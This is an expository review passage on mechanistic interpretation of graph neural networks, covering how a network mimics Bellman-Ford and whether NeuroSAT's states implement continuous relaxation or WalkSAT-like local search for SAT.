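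For each graph and step, they combined the node vectors into one by taking the maximum of each of the 128 numbers over all nodes. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Three directions captured 96.4% of the variance, compared with the 2.3% expected if the points were spread evenly across all 128 dimensions. Most of this variance is movement from one step to the next. When each graph's whole path counted as a single point, three directions captured 63.5%. The paths therefore occupy a small part of the available space, but a plot of them can't show whether node *c* held a 7 after the second step, because each vector combines all the nodes.

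The researchers also asked whether graphs on which Bellman-Ford makes the same choices follow similar paths. To create such graphs, they gave every node *u* a number *h*(*u*) and changed the weight of each edge from *u* to *v* to

$$\hat w(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v).$$

Along any route, the numbers of the nodes in between cancel out. All routes from the source to a given node therefore change in length by the same amount, and the algorithm picks the same predecessors at every step. On the four-node graph, if *h*(*b*) is 0.5 and the rest are 0, the edge from *s* to *b* has length 0.5 instead of 1 and the edge from *b* to *a* has length 2.5 instead of 2, so the route to *a* through *b* still has length 3.

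In the plots, each graph's variants formed a cluster clearly separate from those of other graphs. Mirjanić and colleagues conclude that the network groups graphs by how the algorithm runs on them. But the variants of one graph also share all their edges and have similar weights, so a network that merely preserved its input might produce the same clusters. A stricter comparison would change the weights by the same amount but in a way that alters the algorithm's choices.

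An intervention gave firmer evidence. The states in each cluster varied mostly along one direction, and if the network didn't use that direction, changing the states along it should not reduce accuracy. The unmodified network was 93.6% accurate. Adding random noise along the main direction lowered accuracy to 88.6%, while noise in a random direction lowered it only to 93.2%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. Removing the main direction from the states lowered accuracy to 63.5%, so the network does use the information stored there.

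### Where the network departs from the algorithm

Mirjanić and colleagues compared the network's final predictions with those of Bellman-Ford and three deliberately faulty versions of it. The first compared only the weights of single edges and ignored the distance so far, the second multiplied distances by a constant, and the third added noise to them. The network agreed most with the correct algorithm and least with the version that ignored the distance so far.

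The intermediate steps were more informative about the network's mistakes. Only about 1% of nodes never had the right predecessor at any step. The network had nearly all the other wrong final predictions right at an earlier step, then changed them. In one ten-node graph, a more powerful network called Triplet-GMPNN had the right predecessor for every node it had reached after four steps. It needed a fifth step only to reach the last node, but in that step it also switched three other nodes to wrong predecessors. The distances it gave for the two competing routes to these nodes were 1.69 and 1.60, 1.41 and 1.45, and 1.79 and 1.71.

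Their explanation is that maximum aggregation lets the training signal flow back only through the winning message. If two messages are nearly equal and the wrong one wins, training adjusts that one and learns nothing about the other. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted sum of the messages $m_u$,

$$z_v = \sum_{u} \frac{\exp(m_u / T)}{\sum_k \exp(m_k / T)}\, m_u,$$

where *T* is a temperature. With *T* = 0.01, the value they used, messages of 1.00 and 0.99 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so both receive some of the training signal. With messages of 1.00 and 0.90, the larger one gets practically all the weight, as it would under a maximum.

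Another failure occurred at distances longer than those common in training. When the researchers halved the share of node pairs joined by an edge, shortest paths became longer and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling all the edge weights down restored accuracy, which showed that the size of the numbers had caused the drop. Every prediction with a distance above 1.5 was wrong. Triplet-GMPNN did not have this problem.

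Their remedy was decay, which multiplies all states by 0.9 after each step to keep them in the range seen during training. Decay fits Bellman-Ford poorly because it shrinks the contribution of a path's early edges relative to its later ones. To run the algorithm exactly, the network would have to learn to scale the states back up, which would cancel the remedy.

On the sparser graphs, the softmax version of the simple network reached 96.5%. Results with Triplet-GMPNN on the 30 tasks of the CLRS benchmark were mixed. Softmax beat the unmodified network on 15 tasks, decay did so on 10, and the combination did so on 11. Mirjanić and colleagues stress that one of the three modified versions came first on most tasks, but the unmodified network came first on 11, more than the seven or eight expected if all four versions were equally good.

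The states moved little after the fifth step, which the researchers describe as convergence to an attractor, a region that nearby states move toward. Yet running the network for longer than the algorithm needs lowered its accuracy, which would not happen if the network ran Bellman-Ford exactly. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes a more drastic way to prevent drift, by forcing states to be combinations of a finite set of predefined values. When trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps, such networks reproduce them perfectly.

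### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT learned without any such steps. As formulas, its clause update and the literal update that follows it are:

$$h_c^{(t+1)} = U_C\Big(h_c^{(t)},\ \sum_{\ell \in c} M_L\big(h_\ell^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

$$h_\ell^{(t+1)} = U_L\Big(h_\ell^{(t)},\ h_{\neg\ell}^{(t)},\ \sum_{c \ni \ell} M_C\big(h_c^{(t+1)}\big)\Big)$$

Here *c* is a clause and ℓ a literal. The message functions $M_L$ and $M_C$ are small feedforward networks. The update functions $U_C$ and $U_L$ are LSTMs, recurrent units that also carry a second vector as memory. Each state is a vector of 128 numbers. After the last iteration, another small network turns each literal's state into a number, its vote, and the average vote determines the predicted probability that the formula is satisfiable.

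A network could score well on carelessly chosen formulas just by counting clauses. To prevent this, Selsam and colleagues added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. Both versions went into the training set, which contained millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. A formula with 40 variables has about a thousand literal occurrences, and the two versions differ in one. A recurrent network that read the clauses as a plain sequence never got above 50% accuracy, even on its training data.

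On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was 85% accurate. It was right about 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. The literals' votes over the iterations suggest why. On formulas that the network classifies as satisfiable, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable" for several iterations. A few scattered literals then switch to "satisfiable" without much effect on the average. Suddenly, all the votes change to a strong "satisfiable" and stop changing. On formulas that the network classifies as unsatisfiable, the votes remain weak for as long as it runs. Selsam and colleagues infer that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

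### Reading an assignment from the clusters

If that inference is right, the assignment should be somewhere in the states. A two-dimensional plot of the literal states shows it clearly, although the votes contain it only by chance. Literals that end up true are mixed with those that end up false before the swing, and the two groups form separate clusters after it.

To decode an assignment, Selsam and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to find two cluster centres, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. They put a variable *x* in the first group if

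$$\lVert h_x - \Delta_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\neg x} - \Delta_2 \rVert^2 < \lVert h_x - \Delta_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\neg x} - \Delta_1 \rVert^2$$

and in the second group otherwise. Suppose each state were a single number, with the centres at 1 and −1, and *x* were at 0.1 and ¬*x* at 0.6. Both literals are nearer to 1, but they can't both have the same truth value. The left side comes to 3.37 and the right side to 1.37, so *x* joins the group at −1. Nothing in this procedure says which group is true, so the researchers tried both possibilities. One of them satisfied the formula for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the 73% that the network classified correctly.

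This is strong evidence that the states contain an assignment, because anyone can check the assignment against the formula, and a decoder this simple could hardly solve a formula with 40 variables and about 200 clauses by itself. Clusters alone would be weaker evidence, because a network of the same design can form them without searching for an assignment. Selsam and colleagues trained the design on different data, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of a few small contradictions. The literal states again formed clusters, but the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster in 98% of cases. This network had learned to recognise contradictions instead of searching for assignments.

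Running NeuroSAT for longer let it solve larger problems. With the 26 iterations used in training, it solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, and with about four times as many iterations it solved 25%. Given 512 iterations, it also solved 85% of 4,888 formulas that encoded puzzles on small graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that no two neighbours match. Survey propagation, a well-known message-passing algorithm for satisfiability, solved none of them on its own. Selsam and colleagues take this as a sign that NeuroSAT had learned something different from survey propagation. Its success after hundreds of iterations rules out a procedure with a fixed number of steps, but leaves open many known algorithms that improve a candidate solution step by step.

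### Two candidate algorithms

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compared NeuroSAT with two algorithms of this kind. They considered semidefinite relaxation the closer match. It takes MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, and replaces true and false with vectors that can vary continuously.

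Each variable $x_i$ first gets a number $y_i$ that is either 1 or −1, and an extra number $y_0$ stands for "true". The variable $x_i$ is true if $y_i = y_0$. The clause $x_1 \lor x_2$ fails only if both variables are false, so its value is

$$1 - \frac{1 - y_0 y_1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - y_0 y_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\big(3 + y_0 y_1 + y_0 y_2 - y_1 y_2\big).$$

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its two variables is true and 0 if neither is. Adding the values of all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses.

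The relaxation then replaces each number with a vector of length 1, and each product with the dot product of two vectors. A solver starts from random vectors and moves them to increase the total. Vectors of variables that will be true approach $y_0$, and those of variables that will be false move to the opposite side. Finally, the solver rounds by setting $x_i$ to true if $y_0 \cdot y_i$ is positive. For clauses of two literals, a variant that rounds with a random dividing plane satisfies on average at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of clauses.

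For the formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2)$, the terms containing $y_1$ cancel and the total is $1.5 + 0.5\, y_0 \cdot y_2$. It reaches its maximum of 2 when $y_2$ equals $y_0$, which corresponds to setting $x_2$ to true. Adding the clause $\neg x_2$ makes the total exactly 2 for every arrangement of the vectors, so no assignment can satisfy all three clauses.

Vectors can also score higher than any assignment. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie 60 degrees on either side of $y_0$, the single clause $x_1 \lor x_2$ gets a value of 1.125. A high total therefore doesn't prove that a formula is satisfiable, and the rounded assignment still needs checking.

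The other candidate, belief propagation, estimates the share of satisfying assignments in which each variable is true. In the two-clause formula, the share is 1 for $x_2$ and one half for $x_1$. Variables and clauses exchange messages to revise these estimates, which are exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. To turn the estimates into a solution, decimation fixes the variables with the most extreme values, simplifies the formula and runs belief propagation again. Here it would set $x_2$ to true, which removes both clauses. Survey propagation extends the method with a third value for undecided variables.

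### Comparing NeuroSAT with the candidates

Hůla and colleagues first simplified the network. They reduced each node's state from 128 numbers to 16, removed the message functions so that nodes send their states directly, and computed the votes with a linear layer. They also started training on formulas with five variables, then gradually added larger formulas and more iterations. With this schedule, the simplified network reached the original accuracy of 85% in 34 minutes, compared with 3 hours 44 minutes without the schedule and 5 hours 23 minutes for the original network.

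In their first test, they ignored the votes and divided each formula's literal states into two clusters. They then computed a silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other, and classified the formula as satisfiable if the score exceeded a threshold chosen on the training set. This was also 85% accurate, so cluster separation predicts satisfiability about as well as the voting layer does. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the voting layer measures this separation, since the two methods could be wrong about different formulas.

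They next looked for a counterpart to the vector $y_0$, for which NeuroSAT has no node. They took the formulas that one of the two cluster assignments satisfied and averaged the states of the true literals and, separately, those of the false ones. True literals from different formulas lay close to the average true vector and far from the average false one. The network thus represents "true" in the same region for every formula, so a researcher no longer has to try both assignments.

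With this estimate, they could compute the relaxation's total from the network's states. They ran the network on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause, for which the total is easy to write down. After each iteration, they centred the states of the positive literals, scaled them to length 1, and computed the total from these states and the estimated $y_0$. The total rose over the iterations and levelled off somewhat below the value found by a semidefinite solver. Running a conventional optimiser from the final states closed the gap in most cases. The products involving $y_0$ changed most, which suggests that a poor estimate of $y_0$ caused part of the gap.

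They also trained the network on a similar objective, extended to clauses of any length, instead of on the single bit. The network then classified about 73% of formulas correctly. Optimising the vectors for this objective without a network gave about 65% accuracy.

### What the rising total can establish

A rising total does not identify the algorithm. Vectors in random directions have dot products close to 0, which gives each two-literal clause a value of about 0.75. Vectors that have settled into a true and a false cluster give each satisfied clause a value of 1. So the total must rise for any procedure that starts from scattered states and ends with clusters encoding a good assignment. It would rise even if a network found the assignment by an entirely different method and only then moved its states into the clusters.

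The choice of $y_0$ makes a rise even more likely. Hůla and colleagues describe $y_0$ in one place as the average over many formulas and in another as the average over the literals set to true in the formula's own decoded solution. Either way, it is derived from the network's final states, so measuring whether the states approach $y_0$ over the iterations partly measures whether they approach their own final values.

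The formulas in this test also differ from the training data, in which only a few clauses had two literals. And if NeuroSAT simply maximised this kind of objective, training on the objective itself should do about as well as training on the single bit, but it did worse. The shortfall is larger than the difference between 73% and 85%, because the network trained on the objective answers "satisfiable" only when its assignment works, so it is always right about unsatisfiable formulas. If half the formulas are satisfiable, 73% overall means it solved about 46% of those, against 70% for the original NeuroSAT.

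A more specific test would examine the direction of each update. For the clause $x_1 \lor x_2$, the total rises fastest if $y_1$ moves in the direction of

$$\frac{1}{4}\,(y_0 - y_2).$$

This is zero when $x_2$ is already true, so the clause exerts no pull on $x_1$. When $x_2$ is false, it is half of $y_0$, a strong pull towards "true". Summing these pulls over all clauses, adding the result to $y_1$ and rescaling to length 1 would be an ordinary message-passing update. One could check whether the network's changes point the same way, including early on, when most literals are still undecided. Hůla and colleagues did not report such a check. They write that how the network optimises its states remains to be determined, and leave reverse engineering the algorithm to future work.

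Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023) proved in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* that message-passing networks of moderate size can learn powerful algorithms based on semidefinite programming. That makes the hypothesis possible, but they designed their networks for this purpose, and the proof doesn't cover what NeuroSAT learned from one bit of supervision per formula.

### Sampling and decimation

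The two candidate algorithms also suggested ways to solve more formulas with the same trained weights. A solver for the relaxation can start from different random vectors, so Hůla and colleagues started the literals from different random states. This often led to different solutions. It also removes a limitation of the original network, in which $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ have identical states at every iteration if they play the same role in the formula.

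They took decimation from belief propagation, using the distances from each variable's state to the average true and false vectors in place of estimated probabilities. If the first pass failed, they fixed the variables whose states were close to one of the two vectors, simplified the formula and ran the network again. The table gives the share of satisfiable problems solved.

| Problem | One start | 32 starts | 16 starts, then decimation | Belief propagation |
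|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 80.0% | 89.1% | 94% | 42.3% |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 56.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 32.5% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 47.5% | 96.0% | 100% | 15.0% |
| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0.5% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 17.5% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 6.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra starts. On the random formulas, 16 starts alone solved 88.8%, and decimation added about five percentage points. Decimation's success shows that a state close to one of the average vectors usually belongs to a variable with the right value, so the distances behave somewhat like confidence levels. But many kinds of solver would benefit from fixing their most confident variables and trying again. A single run of belief propagation without decimation (last column) solved far fewer problems than the network did from one start, so NeuroSAT is unlikely to be running plain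 belief propagation.

### Later networks and longer runs

*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) studied simpler variants of NeuroSAT. Most of them had one node per variable instead of one per literal, a plain recurrent update instead of the LSTM, and states scaled to length 1 after every iteration. The states again started out scattered, then separated into two clusters that often corresponded to the best assignment. This happened even in networks trained only to classify formulas, where clustering the states recovered a satisfying assignment for 52% to 59% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables.

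Mojžíšek and colleagues also counted the unsatisfied clauses after each iteration. A random assignment to a 40-variable formula leaves about 21 of 228 clauses unsatisfied. The network's count fell steeply in the first iterations and then slowly, to an average of about one. On some formulas, particularly unsatisfiable ones, it fluctuated and occasionally ended higher than an earlier minimum. They consider this pattern typical of iterative optimisation. But they had trained this network to output assignments that satisfy as many clauses as possible, so a falling count is less informative about it than it would be about NeuroSAT.

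Mojžíšek and colleagues observed that the networks got stuck at inferior solutions from some starting points. This counts against semidefinite relaxation in the strict sense, because that problem is convex and a solver cannot get stuck in this way. The researchers conclude that whatever objective the networks implicitly optimise is not convex.

Longer runs and repeated starts helped here too, raising accuracy on 40-variable formulas from 84% with 25 iterations and one start to 93% with 125 iterations and five starts. The next table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that each of two networks solved within 100 iterations. One network was trained on formulas with up to 40 variables and the other on formulas with up to 100.

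| Variables in test formulas | Trained on up to 40 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

The right-hand column rises unexpectedly at 200 variables, but the difference at 400 is large. Both networks have the same design and ran under the same limit, so the difference must come from their weights. If both had learned the same general algorithm equally well, the size of the training formulas would have mattered much less. The network trained on small formulas may have learned a version of the algorithm that works best at that size, or a less exact version whose errors add up.

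Hůla and colleagues suggest stopping the iterations once the states no longer change much, as one does with an optimiser. This is reasonable for NeuroSAT, whose states settle when it finds a solution, but it doesn't work for all recurrent networks. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives examples from another kind of network in which the answer stays wrong while the state barely changes, and others in which the right answer appears while the state is still changing.

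Mojžíšek and colleagues propose that the updates are steps of gradient descent on a sphere and that the final layer does the rounding. The plain recurrent update makes this easier to test than the LSTM did, but they leave deriving the equations from a trained network to future work. Without that derivation, the falling number of unsatisfied clauses fits other procedures just as well, including local search that flips individual variables, which *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) attributes to NeuroSAT.

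## Matching node states to the quantities a local search uses

A local search assigns true or false to every variable, then improves the assignment by flipping variables' values. It counts clauses to decide which variable to flip. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues calculated the same counts for NeuroSAT's assignment after each iteration and checked whether the network's node states followed them.

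### WalkSAT and support

WalkSAT is a popular local search for SAT. Seitz, Alava and Orponen (2005), in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, give its standard form. It starts from a random assignment and repeats three steps until every clause is satisfied or it runs out of time:

1. Pick a random unsatisfied clause.
2. If flipping one of its variables would leave every satisfied clause satisfied, flip that variable.
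3. Otherwise, flip a random variable of the clause with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* flip the one that breaks the fewest satisfied clauses.

A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are all true in the formula

$$(x \lor \neg y \lor \neg z) \land (\neg x \lor \neg y \lor \neg z).$$

In the first clause, *x* is true and the other two literals are false, so *x* supports it. The second clause is unsatisfied. Flipping *x* would satisfy the second clause but break the first. Flipping *y* would also satisfy the second clause and would break nothing, because *y* supports no clause. WalkSAT therefore flips *y* or *z*. If it flips *y*, the first clause no longer has a supporter because it has two true literals, and *y* now supports the second clause.

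A variable's support is the number of clauses it supports, which is exactly the number that flipping it would break. Shoham and colleagues also treat support as a measure of confidence. If a variable with a support of six has the wrong value, correcting it breaks six clauses, and other variables must then change to repair them. An assignment that is already close to a solution is unlikely to need all these changes.

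### An assignment and its support in one component

Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 iterations on satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, although its training formulas had at most 40. Every clause had three literals. Random formulas like these get harder to solve as their density, the number of clauses per variable, approaches about 4.26, above which most have no solution. The researchers used sparse random formulas with densities from 0.5 to 1.6 and dense ones from 3.75 to 4.25. They also used planted formulas with densities up to 15.5, made by choosing an assignment and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies.

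They applied principal component analysis to the literal states and, separately, to the clause states, averaging over all iterations and formulas of a type. The first of the 128 components accounted for about 90% of the variance and the second about 8%.

The sign of a literal's first component gives its truth value. A literal and its negation usually had opposite signs, but on average they had the same sign for 7.3% of variables in sparse formulas, 3.2% in dense ones and 2.0% in planted ones. In those cases, the researchers set the literal with the larger value to true. The assignment after 500 iterations satisfied every planted formula and every random formula with a density of up to 3.8, but only 43% of random formulas at a density of 4.25.

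Support appears first in the clause states. Among clauses with exactly one true literal, the first component was positive for 61% in sparse formulas, 89% in dense ones and 97% in planted ones. These rates alone don't show how well the component separates such clauses from those with two or three true literals, because they leave out the clauses in the second group that also had a positive value. A plot for one formula shows a fairly clear separation.

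Each literal then receives the sum of its clauses' messages, and the absolute value of the sum's first component grows with the variable's support. The table lists the range of this value for each level of support in dense formulas and the share of variables that fell within it.

| | Support 0 | Support 1 | Support 2 | Support 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of first component | 0–1.5 | 1.6–2.8 | 2.4–3.0 | 2.6–3.2 |
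| Solved | 81% | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Failed, close to a solution | 60% | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Failed, far from any solution | 46% | 43% | 54% | 61% |

The ranges overlap, so a value of 2.7 fits a support of 1, 2 or 3. The component mainly separates variables with no support from the rest, which is the distinction required for WalkSAT's second step.

Shoham and colleagues take the lower rates in failed runs as a sign that the network needs support to succeed. Their appendix reverses two of the numbers, however, so that runs ending close to a solution encoded zero support less well (46%) than runs ending far from one (60%). Whichever version is correct, a poor match could result from failure rather than cause it. If many literals are still undecided, small changes in their states alter the decoded assignment and therefore the support of many variables.

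### Backbone variables

The backbone of a formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. A variable with no support in a satisfying assignment can't belong to the backbone, since flipping it would give another satisfying assignment. In some formulas, the solutions form separate clusters, and Seitz and colleagues note that each cluster may have its own backbone.

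To test whether NeuroSAT recognises backbone variables, Shoham and colleagues took planted formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses (a density of 15). They chose three variables and added one clause on them that the planted assignment does not satisfy. When the three variables were outside the backbone, the formula remained satisfiable and the plot of literal states looked the same. When they belonged to the backbone, the formula became unsatisfiable, and the network moved the three variables into the range typical of zero support. The researchers checked 100 such plots by eye and found the same pattern consistently.

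The network doesn't need to represent the backbone to do this. When the three variables belong to the backbone, they are also the variables of a clause that stays unsatisfied, and WalkSAT would single them out for that reason. The experiment also shows that the first component isn't just a count of support. At a density of 15, each variable appears in 45 clauses on average and supports about six of them under the planted assignment. If the network still held that assignment, the three variables had high support, but their first component was typical of variables with no support.

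A second experiment used random formulas with 100 variables, of which 30% to 90% belonged to the backbone. When the network found a solution, no backbone variable had a first component between −2 and 2, roughly the range for zero support. When it failed, at least one did. The result for solved formulas follows largely from how the network encodes support, because a backbone variable must support at least one clause in every solution. The result for failed runs is weak, because it requires only one of the dozens of backbone variables to be in that range.

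### What the first iteration can contain

After the first iteration, the decoded assignment was exactly the majority vote, which sets a variable to true if it appears unnegated at least as often as negated. Many SAT heuristics start from this assignment, though standard WalkSAT does not.

NeuroSAT could hardly have produced any other result. All literals start with the same vector and every clause in these formulas has three literals, so all clause states are still identical after their first update. Literals can then differ only in how many clauses they appear in. Training determined only whether the more frequent literal comes out as true or false.

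Shoham and colleagues also used the states to estimate how many clauses each variable appears in. In a plot of the two components, variables with the same count lie along a common curve, so the researchers checked which curve each variable was closest to. In dense formulas, the closest curve was the right one for 83% of variables that appear once, 49% of those that appear twice, 65% of those that appear three to five times and 76% of those that appear more often. The curves are close together, so even 49% is better than it may seem. But a network that sums messages can encode such counts even with random weights, and the researchers report no comparison with an untrained network.

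To test whether fewer numbers were enough, they kept only the 16 largest of the 128 entries in each component and set the rest to zero. They describe the results as almost identical, which was true for the truth values and the clause states. But with only these entries, the first assignment differed from the majority vote by 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the type of formula. The table doesn't give a unit, but for two simplified networks the appendix lists values from 14.5 to 20 in the same column, so the numbers are probably fractions and percentages of the same quantity. If so, the 16 entries gave the wrong majority value for 14% to 20% of variables.

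### NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm

Shoham and colleagues combined these findings into a short algorithm:

1. Start from the majority vote.
2. In the first 30 iterations, compute the support of every variable.
3. In each later iteration, choose a variable at random, with a higher probability the lower its support, and flip it.
4. After 500 iterations, return the assignment.

The researchers call the third step a variant of WalkSAT. They took its probabilities from 100 runs of the network on formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1. They say the rewrite captures the principles that guide NeuroSAT but does not reproduce it exactly.

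The third step leaves out the most important part of WalkSAT, the requirement that the chosen variable appear in an unsatisfied clause. Taken literally, the algorithm would keep flipping variables after finding a solution, whereas NeuroSAT's states settle. The researchers don't report how often the variables that NeuroSAT flips appear in unsatisfied clauses, though they could have checked this. They also give no success rates for the rewrite itself.

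The rewrite leaves the first 30 iterations largely unexplained, and they make up a large part of the search. The network flips tens of variables per iteration in this phase, or at least several hundred in total, and gets closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues make no claim about the principles behind these flips. Over the remaining 470 iterations, the network flips fewer than two variables per iteration on average. That is fewer than 940 flips, or less than one per variable in a formula with 1,500 variables.

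They also observe that NeuroSAT changes only literals whose first component lies between −2 and 2. This is weak evidence about flips, because a value that changes gradually from 3 to −3 must pass through that range before it changes sign under any algorithm.

NeuroSAT also can't run WalkSAT exactly. WalkSAT picks one unsatisfied clause from the whole formula, which requires coordination between distant clauses, but in a single iteration of NeuroSAT a clause exchanges messages only with its own literals. The network also has no source of randomness, so in the two-clause example *y* and *z*, which have identical states, must flip together, whereas WalkSAT flips only one of them. In large random formulas, most variables have different surroundings, and a network could use these differences in place of random choices.

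Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, found parallel flips in networks they had trained, including a NeuroSAT trained only to predict satisfiability. They decoded an assignment after each iteration and counted the flipped variables and unsatisfied clauses. At first, many variables flipped at once and the number of unsatisfied clauses fell quickly. Later, few variables flipped, and some runs got stuck on an assignment that left clauses unsatisfied. Li, Guo and Si compared this to GSAT, a greedy local search that always makes the flip that leaves the most clauses satisfied, but noted that GSAT flips one variable at a time.

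### Smaller networks that copy NeuroSAT

If the states really contain these quantities in a simple form, a much simpler network might be able to compute them. Shoham and colleagues first replaced NeuroSAT's LSTMs with a plain recurrent update and trained the new network on the same data. They then simplified it further. Leaving out constants, the update became

$$h_c^{(t+1)} = \tanh\Big(A \sum_{\ell \in c} h_\ell^{(t)}\Big), \qquad h_\ell^{(t+1)} = \tanh\Big(B \sum_{c \ni \ell} h_c^{(t)} + D\,\big(h_\ell^{(t)} - h_{\neg\ell}^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

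where *A*, *B* and *D* are learned matrices. A clause keeps no memory of its previous state, and the network has 91% fewer parameters than NeuroSAT.

This smaller network did not learn from satisfiability labels. They trained it instead as a student, by compressing its states and NeuroSAT's from 128 numbers to 64 and penalising the difference over 50 iterations. Their text describes the accuracy of both simplified networks as identical to NeuroSAT's, but the appendix gives different numbers for random formulas:

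| Density | NeuroSAT | Plain recurrent update | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

With 400 formulas per density, the student's deficit is unlikely to be due to chance. All three networks solved at least 96% of planted formulas. The student therefore copied a procedure that works on the easier formulas but lost something that matters on the hard ones. It may lack clause memory, or it may be an imperfect copy.

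Shoham and colleagues regard the student as proof that the concepts are teachable. But the student was trained to reproduce the compressed states, which may contain much besides support and truth values. A more specific test would be to train a network to reproduce only those quantities and then see whether it solves formulas.

### A faster WalkSAT

They also used support to modify WalkSAT. With probability 2/3, their version, SupportSAT-01, flips a variable that has no support and appears in an unsatisfied clause. With probability 1/3, it flips a variable with a support of 1. They report that, on 40 formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, it converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT and also faster than WalkSAT++, a version that flips a variable without support whenever it can. NeuroSAT needed the fewest iterations, but each of its iterations updates every variable and can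 flip many, while a WalkSAT step flips only one.

The baseline may have been weak. Shoham and colleagues' plain WalkSAT doesn't first look for a flip that breaks no satisfied clause, a rule that Seitz and colleagues include in the standard algorithm. WalkSAT++ is therefore the fairer comparison. For plain WalkSAT, Shoham and colleagues set the probability of a random move to 0.1 after trying values in steps of 0.1. Seitz and colleagues found that near the satisfiability threshold, the standard version works best with a probability of about 0.57, and that its speed depends strongly on this setting. If WalkSAT++ also ran with 0.1, better tuning might have reduced or removed SupportSAT-01's advantage.

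Even a large speed-up would show only that support is useful for solving formulas, which designers of SAT heuristics already knew. NeuroSAT also solved fewer formulas than local search in a benchmark, despite its low iteration count. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with three literals per clause and up to 256 variables. A version trained without labels solved 84.48% of the satisfiable test formulas, while a local search similar to WalkSAT solved 99.98%. For very large formulas, they estimate that NeuroSAT stops finding solutions at a density of about 3.8, compared with 4.2 for the local search.

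The version they trained with labels did much worse than the version trained without them. This is hard to reconcile with the 58% success rate that Shoham and colleagues report at a density of 4.2 for a network trained with labels on far smaller formulas. The networks had different training data, so neither result refutes the other, but success rates clearly don't carry over from one trained NeuroSAT to another.

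### Why continuous relaxation predicts much the same

Hůla and colleagues instead interpret NeuroSAT's literal states as vectors that move continuously to satisfy more clauses. They tracked a simplified network over 40 iterations on formulas with two literals per clause, whereas Shoham and colleagues used the full network on formulas with three literals per clause, and their account of the flips starts at iteration 31. The network might optimise continuously at first and then flip single variables. Since NeuroSAT uses the same update in every iteration, one set of weights would have to produce both behaviours.

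The two readings also have more in common than their names suggest. Let $u_x$ be a number between −1 for false and 1 for true that says how close *x* is to either value. Under the objective on which Hůla and colleagues trained one of their networks, the pull of a clause, described earlier for two literals, extends to three. The clause $x \lor y \lor z$ pulls *x* towards true with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-u_y}{2} \cdot \frac{1-u_z}{2}.$$

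If *y* and *z* are both false, the pull is 1/2, and if either is true, it is 0. When every variable is fully true or false, a variable is therefore held at its present value by the clauses it supports and pushed away from it by the unsatisfied clauses in which it appears. The net pull towards its present value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{clauses it supports} - \text{unsatisfied clauses containing it}).$$

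A continuous optimiser thus computes support as part of its ordinary update. The term in brackets is also the net number of clauses that a flip would lose, which GSAT minimises. In the two-clause example, *x* supports one clause and appears in one unsatisfied clause, so its pull is 0. The pull on both *y* and *z* is −1/2, so they move towards false.

The relaxation also predicts the majority vote. If all variables start at 0, each clause pulls each of its three literals towards true with a strength of 1/8, so the first step moves every variable towards the value that makes its more frequent literal true. Variables with low support would also flip most often, because little keeps them at their current value. Most of the evidence for local search therefore supports continuous relaxation equally well.

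The added clause in the planted formulas is an exception. One unsatisfied clause should offset only one of about six supported ones, so plain gradient steps would have left the three variables firmly in place. A more elaborate optimiser could explain why they shifted. Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest that such networks may run a primal-dual method, which keeps a second set of variables for the constraints. A clause's weight can then grow while the clause stays unsatisfied, and NeuroSAT's clause states have the memory this would require.

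Hůla and colleagues also scaled every state to length 1 before computing their objective. This discards the state's overall size, which is where Shoham and colleagues found support. Each analysis therefore highlights the feature that fits its own interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that the features researchers find in a network's activity are not the only way to decompose it, so mechanisms built from them remain underdetermined.

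### An experiment to separate the two readings

Neither group changed a literal's state during a run and then let the network continue. Making this change both early and late in runs of one network on the same formulas could show which interpretation is right.

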